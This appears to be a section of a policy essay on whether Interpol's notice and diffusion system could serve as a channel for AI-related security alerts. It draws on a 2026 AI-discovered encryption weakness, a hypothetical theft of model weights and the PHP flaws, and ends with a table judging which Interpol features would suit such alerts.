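| "Recent months" | The US government | The findings themselves, from the companies |
| By 3 December | Britain's cyber agency | Enough to call the discovery "new" and "valid" |
| Not public | Cloudflare | Enough for Prince to call the matter serious |
| 2 December | Everyone else | That AI companies had found weaknesses in encryption now in use |
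| 5 December | Everyone else | That Anthropic and OpenAI had each found some, and that the newer US standards were unaffected |

Nobody has officially named the weak algorithms. The companies are also withholding their methods, and Ollie Whitehouse, the British agency's chief technology officer, would not say whether an attack would need a quantum computer.

This secrecy was only partly effective, because advice on defence reveals what is vulnerable. On 2 December the NSA told operators of sensitive networks to remove several encryption methods, including some that websites widely use (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a well-known cryptography library, inferred from the list that the hidden discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves, a common type of encryption. The security expert Bruce Schneier then said a reliable source had told him that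 one such curve, P-256, was "broken", a word that cryptographers use more loosely than most people do. Prince advised assuming that RSA, another common system, was affected too. But the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026).

It is not publicly known whether any other government received a private warning. Germany's cybersecurity agency recommended a quick switch to quantum-safe encryption on 3 December (*BSI empfiehlt zügigen Umstieg auf quantensichere Kryptografie*, 2026), but it could have done so after reading the American announcement. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN covered the public warning the next day (*NSA and Big Tech sound alarm over AI threat to encryption*, 2026), but its report doesn't show whether Chinese officials had already heard from the US government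 through the incident channel the two governments agreed to in September. A discovery might not count as an "incident" under that agreement.

The next government with a secret like this one may not be American, since China may have findings of its own to share or withhold. In a report published on 30 November, researchers at universities in Finland and China credited Chinese AI models with helping to find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in technologies meant to resist future computers, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026).

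### A true warning that people misread

The American announcement of 2 December contained two messages that seemed to conflict. The NSA urged operators of the most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption, which uses algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency and the White House cyber office said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The two messages can both be right because replacing encryption takes years, but few people outside the field would see that at once.

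Anthropic had accidentally added to the confusion on 30 November by publishing research on a theoretical attack against the post-quantum standards themselves. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the threat after the mixed messages, while bitcoin plunged. An American official eventually said that people didn't have to hoard food.

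On 3 December Whitehouse said the secret discovery concerned other algorithms and was "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's published research. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to move quickly. Late that afternoon NIST (2026), the American standards institute, issued a statement. Soghoian points out that the statement expressed confidence in the post-quantum standards but seemed to address only the published research.

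Adam Segal's *What the NSA's Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means* calls the coordination between the companies and the government a positive sign. It probably was, at least within the United States. The companies went to the authorities before the press, and the authorities told at least one ally. But the companies did not publicly confirm until 5 December that the findings were unrelated to Anthropic's published work. A sentence in the first warning about what was not affected would have prevented much of the confusion without compromising secrecy.

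### The same warning under Interpol's rules

Nobody has reported that Interpol played any part in this episode. As an illustration, suppose Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted Interpol to warn its 196 members in November.

Neither company could have requested a notice, because only national bureaus and international entities can do that. The companies would have had to persuade the American bureau, which would hardly have acted against the NSA's wishes. The British bureau would have faced the same obstacle, since Britain's knowledge came from the United States in confidence. Interpol's General Secretariat can publish a warning on its own initiative, but it needs the consent of whoever supplied the information. A company with an office in Dublin might try the Irish bureau instead, though doing this without the NSA's knowledge would be a considerable risk for an American company.

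The US government would therefore have controlled the alert whichever bureau sent it. The NSA may soon have even more control, because it is considering a rule that would give it a "first look" at any significant code-breaking discovery made with AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this field. That is reasonable for an attack method that could expose military secrets. But the NSA also reads foreign messages, so it could be tempted to let some countries keep using a weak algorithm for another year, though to its credit it called publicly for stronger encryption this time.

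The warning would also have failed Interpol's conditions for an orange notice, which require a national law-enforcement authority to assess a threat as imminent. The American agencies, the British agency and the companies all said this threat was not immediate. The NSA and its British partner are not police forces, so the FBI or a similar body would have had to contradict them by assessing the threat as imminent. Interpol did stretch the word "imminent" to cover the scam centres, but police in that case already knew of victims.

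A purple notice would have been no better, because it describes a method that criminals use. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which he thought would remain "the domain of national security".

Interpol has no notice colour for a danger that may be years away but requires people to start work now. Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for ten years and it needs three years to replace its encryption. If a practical attack is twelve years away, the hospital is already a year late, because someone can copy the encrypted records today and read them when the attack arrives. An AI alert should therefore state separately how soon harm could occur and how long the defence will take.

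### Whether the neutrality rule would bar it

Intelligence agencies could be involved without that by itself breaking the neutrality rule. The source of a request is only one factor in the predominance test, and a warning to stop using a certain algorithm does not accuse anyone. Interpol's lawyers could probably accept a short technical text under the members' 1984 resolution on preventive information.

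Interpol's lawyers would have had to rewrite the American warning. The joint statement of 2 December praises "continued U.S. leadership" in AI and warns of its use by "cybercriminals and our adversaries". The lawyers would surely notice such phrases, since they counted a press release against one request about smuggled goods. The NSA is also part of the Defense Department and had addressed its guidance mainly to classified and military networks.

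Even if the warning is worded neutrally, an official in Tehran might suspect that the NSA wanted Iran to replace a sound algorithm with one the Americans could break. Whitehouse's statement that the discovery is valid would not reassure that official much, because Britain is a close US ally and learned of the discovery from the Americans.

Cryptography offers an unusual way round this problem. Suppose the weakness lets someone forge digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. An Iranian laboratory could create a new test key, keep the secret part, and challenge the Americans to sign a sentence of its choosing. A valid signature would prove that the attack works but reveal very little about the method. This is possible only if the attack can be carried out in a practical amount of time. If the discovery only cuts a task from a trillion years to a million, the Americans can't produce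 a forgery, and somebody has to read the mathematics.

An AI channel could ask a few cryptographers from rival countries to check the claim in confidence and report only whether it is correct. They would need permission to share their conclusion. As Soghoian understands it, the experts who know about the current findings have promised to keep quiet and risk losing access to further information if they speak. Their silence protects the method but leaves the public with rumours on X.

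### Who would receive it, and how Interpol could correct it

A notice would have gone to every member, including Russia and Iran but not Taiwan. It would first have reached police officers, who don't choose the encryption in web browsers. Google and the software community Mozilla sped up their move to stronger algorithms after the announcement, and Whitehouse expected people with automatic updates to receive the improvement without doing anything. About 70 per cent of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection. A warning to a dozen large technology companies might therefore protect more people than one to 196 police bureaus. But it would miss smaller firms that keep important data on their own networks, and Segal expects those firms to struggle. It would also miss government systems in countries that don't use American software.

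Interpol's procedure for correcting a notice would have helped only a little. The December discovery was apparently sound, but the mistaken idea that today's encryption had collapsed was spreading among investors and social media users, who would never have seen a corrected notice on a police network. Any correction also had to reach the readers of Elon Musk, who wrote on X that "older protocols are no longer secure".

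A more serious mistake would occur if the cryptographers later found an error in the discovery. Withdrawing the alert would be easy, but some banks would already have ordered new equipment. They would lose less than the victims of most false alarms, because they needed post-quantum encryption anyway. But Soghoian warns that a rushed change costs more than a planned one and can take important systems offline. A correction would have to state whether recipients should stop, slow down or continue at their old pace.

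### If one state accused another of stealing model weights

The encryption case is relatively easy because the weakness had always existed in the mathematics, so nobody had to be blamed for it. Suppose instead that someone copies the weights of an American model that can write working attack software, and the US government publicly accuses Chinese intelligence. The American bureau asks Interpol for an orange notice that names the Chinese agency, describes the model and lists signs to help network defenders recognise its attacks.

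This request fits Interpol's categories better. Theft is an ordinary crime, the FBI could assess the threat as imminent, and the stolen weights alone would justify an international response under the escalation criteria of Gomez and colleagues. But the neutrality rule would almost certainly block the request because of the public accusation, as it blocked the one about election hackers. China would also protest and could cite the rule against publishing notices that might prejudice a member's interests.

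The American bureau could try again without the accusation. It would explain that an unknown party has copied a model with certain abilities, and that hospitals and power companies should look for certain patterns in their network traffic. Every recipient can use that advice, whoever the thief is.

If the US government had kept its suspicions private, this version would probably pass as technical information for prevention. After a public accusation, the result is harder to predict because Interpol's lawyers consider the general context as well as the text. The election case is still importantly different because that country wanted Interpol's help against particular people, while a technical warning doesn't involve a request to arrest anyone. Interpol could send the warning over I-24/7 without taking a side if its lawyers were willing to judge the message separately from the dispute.

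Removing the blame makes the warning less useful, because a power company in Poland would prepare differently for a foreign intelligence service than for a gang that wants ransom money. If the accusation is true, the warning also goes to the thief's government, which learns how defenders hope to recognise the model and can change the model's behaviour. The United States might reasonably leave the most revealing signs out of the worldwide version and send them directly to a few countries.

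Neutral wording can also hide an accusation. A government might report that a popular Chinese model "contains stolen weights" without mentioning China, and regulators elsewhere might ban the model. If the claim is false, the alert has done what a hostile government would want. Reviewers should therefore ask whether naming a product helps people protect themselves. A hospital needs the name of a flawed program to fix it, but it can usually defend itself against a stolen model without knowing which company supposedly benefited from the theft.

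An AI channel could improve on Interpol's practice by reviewing only the alert itself, regardless of what the sending country's politicians say in public, and by stating on every alert that the channel takes no position on who is responsible. Otherwise, a minister's remarks in an interview could keep a warning from the countries that most need it.

### Telling everyone or telling a few

Two critical flaws in PHP illustrate the choice between a worldwide notice and a restricted diffusion. An estimated 70 per cent of websites use the programming language, and its developers released emergency fixes on 21 October 2026. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

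Word leaked before the fixes were ready, and many people feared that attackers with AI would act first. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reports that by 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks.

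Before a fix exists, each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. Suppose each recipient independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking an alert. The chance of at least one leak is then about 10 per cent with ten recipients (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and about 86 per cent with 196 (1 − 0.99¹⁹⁶). The true chance will vary widely between offices, and a government with its own hackers might use the information without leaking it. A restricted diffusion is clearly better at this stage, because most recipients could do little except take their websites offline.

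The leak's one benefit was that it gave the BBC and others a reason to protect themselves early. This is an argument for telling some large website operators in advance, along with the programmers who write the fix. It is not a strong argument for telling everyone, because a small business with one online shop is unlikely to have staff who can respond overnight.

Once the fix is out, attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, often with help from AI, so any country that hears late is in danger. The alert should then go to all members within minutes. Interpol's present rules let a bureau send a diffusion to countries it chooses and never follow it with a notice. An AI channel should put a deadline on each restricted alert, after which the duty desk releases it to all members unless independent reviewers agree to a short extension.

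The encryption warning needed a wider audience from the start because a defence already existed in the post-quantum standards, recipients could adopt it without knowing the attack method, and the work would take years. Naming the weak algorithms would have shown attackers where to look, but Valsorda's guess suggests that skilled attackers could have narrowed the search anyway. The US government could probably have warned other countries' cyber agencies before 2 December without much added risk, provided it left out the method. Stolen weights fall between the two cases, since general advice is safe to broadcast but the signs of a particular attacker may not be.

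Whoever receives a restricted alert first will have an advantage, so the choice of first recipient should depend on who can fix the problem. The United States evidently told Britain, a close intelligence partner, which is natural for a secret between allies. A channel that rivals are supposed to trust would need a better basis than alliance for that choice. For example, if the best maintainer of a vulnerable program lives in Shenzhen, the first alert should go to that person.

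### Which features of Interpol would suit AI alerts

The verdicts below combine these three cases with Interpol's record.

| Interpol feature | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Duty desk open at all hours | Usable | A flaw like PHP's can become dangerous overnight; the staff would need technical training |
| Secure network that identifies the sender | Usable | It prevents forged alerts, though the sender may still be wrong or lying |
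| "Review incomplete" label on new warnings | Usable | Recipients can prepare a fix while reviewers check the claim |
| Several sources in one notice, with their consent | Usable | Companies could supply the technical facts, as drug companies did for the vaccine alert |
| One national bureau in each country | Usable with changes | It needs links to cyber agencies and companies, since police don't control encryption or website software |
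| Notice to all members | Usable with changes | It suits the encryption warning and any flaw with a fix, but would be reckless before a fix exists |
| Diffusion to chosen members | Usable with changes | The ability to fix the problem should decide who hears first, and a deadline should open the alert to everyone |
| Neutrality rule | Usable with changes | Reviewers should judge the alert's text and ignore public accusations made elsewhere |
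| Withdrawal message to all recipients | Usable with changes | It should give reasons and, when the public has heard the warning, appear in public too |
| Files commission | Usable with changes | Companies need a decision within days from people who can repeat a technical test |
| Loss of sending rights for repeat offenders | Usable with changes | The channel should publish the penalty and keep sending the offender other members' alerts |
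| Only governments and international bodies may request notices | Unsuitable | Anthropic and OpenAI knew first but could not have requested one |
| Conditions for orange and purple notices | Unsuitable | They require an imminent threat or a criminal method, and the encryption weaknesses were neither |
| Review without examining the evidence | Unsuitable | Rivals need proof that a weakness or theft is real, and a test can sometimes provide it |
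| Red notice | Unsuitable | It asks police to detain a person, which repairs no software and invites the abuse of critics |
| Membership that excludes Taiwan | Unsuitable | Its chip factories could be the source of a warning or the target of an attack |
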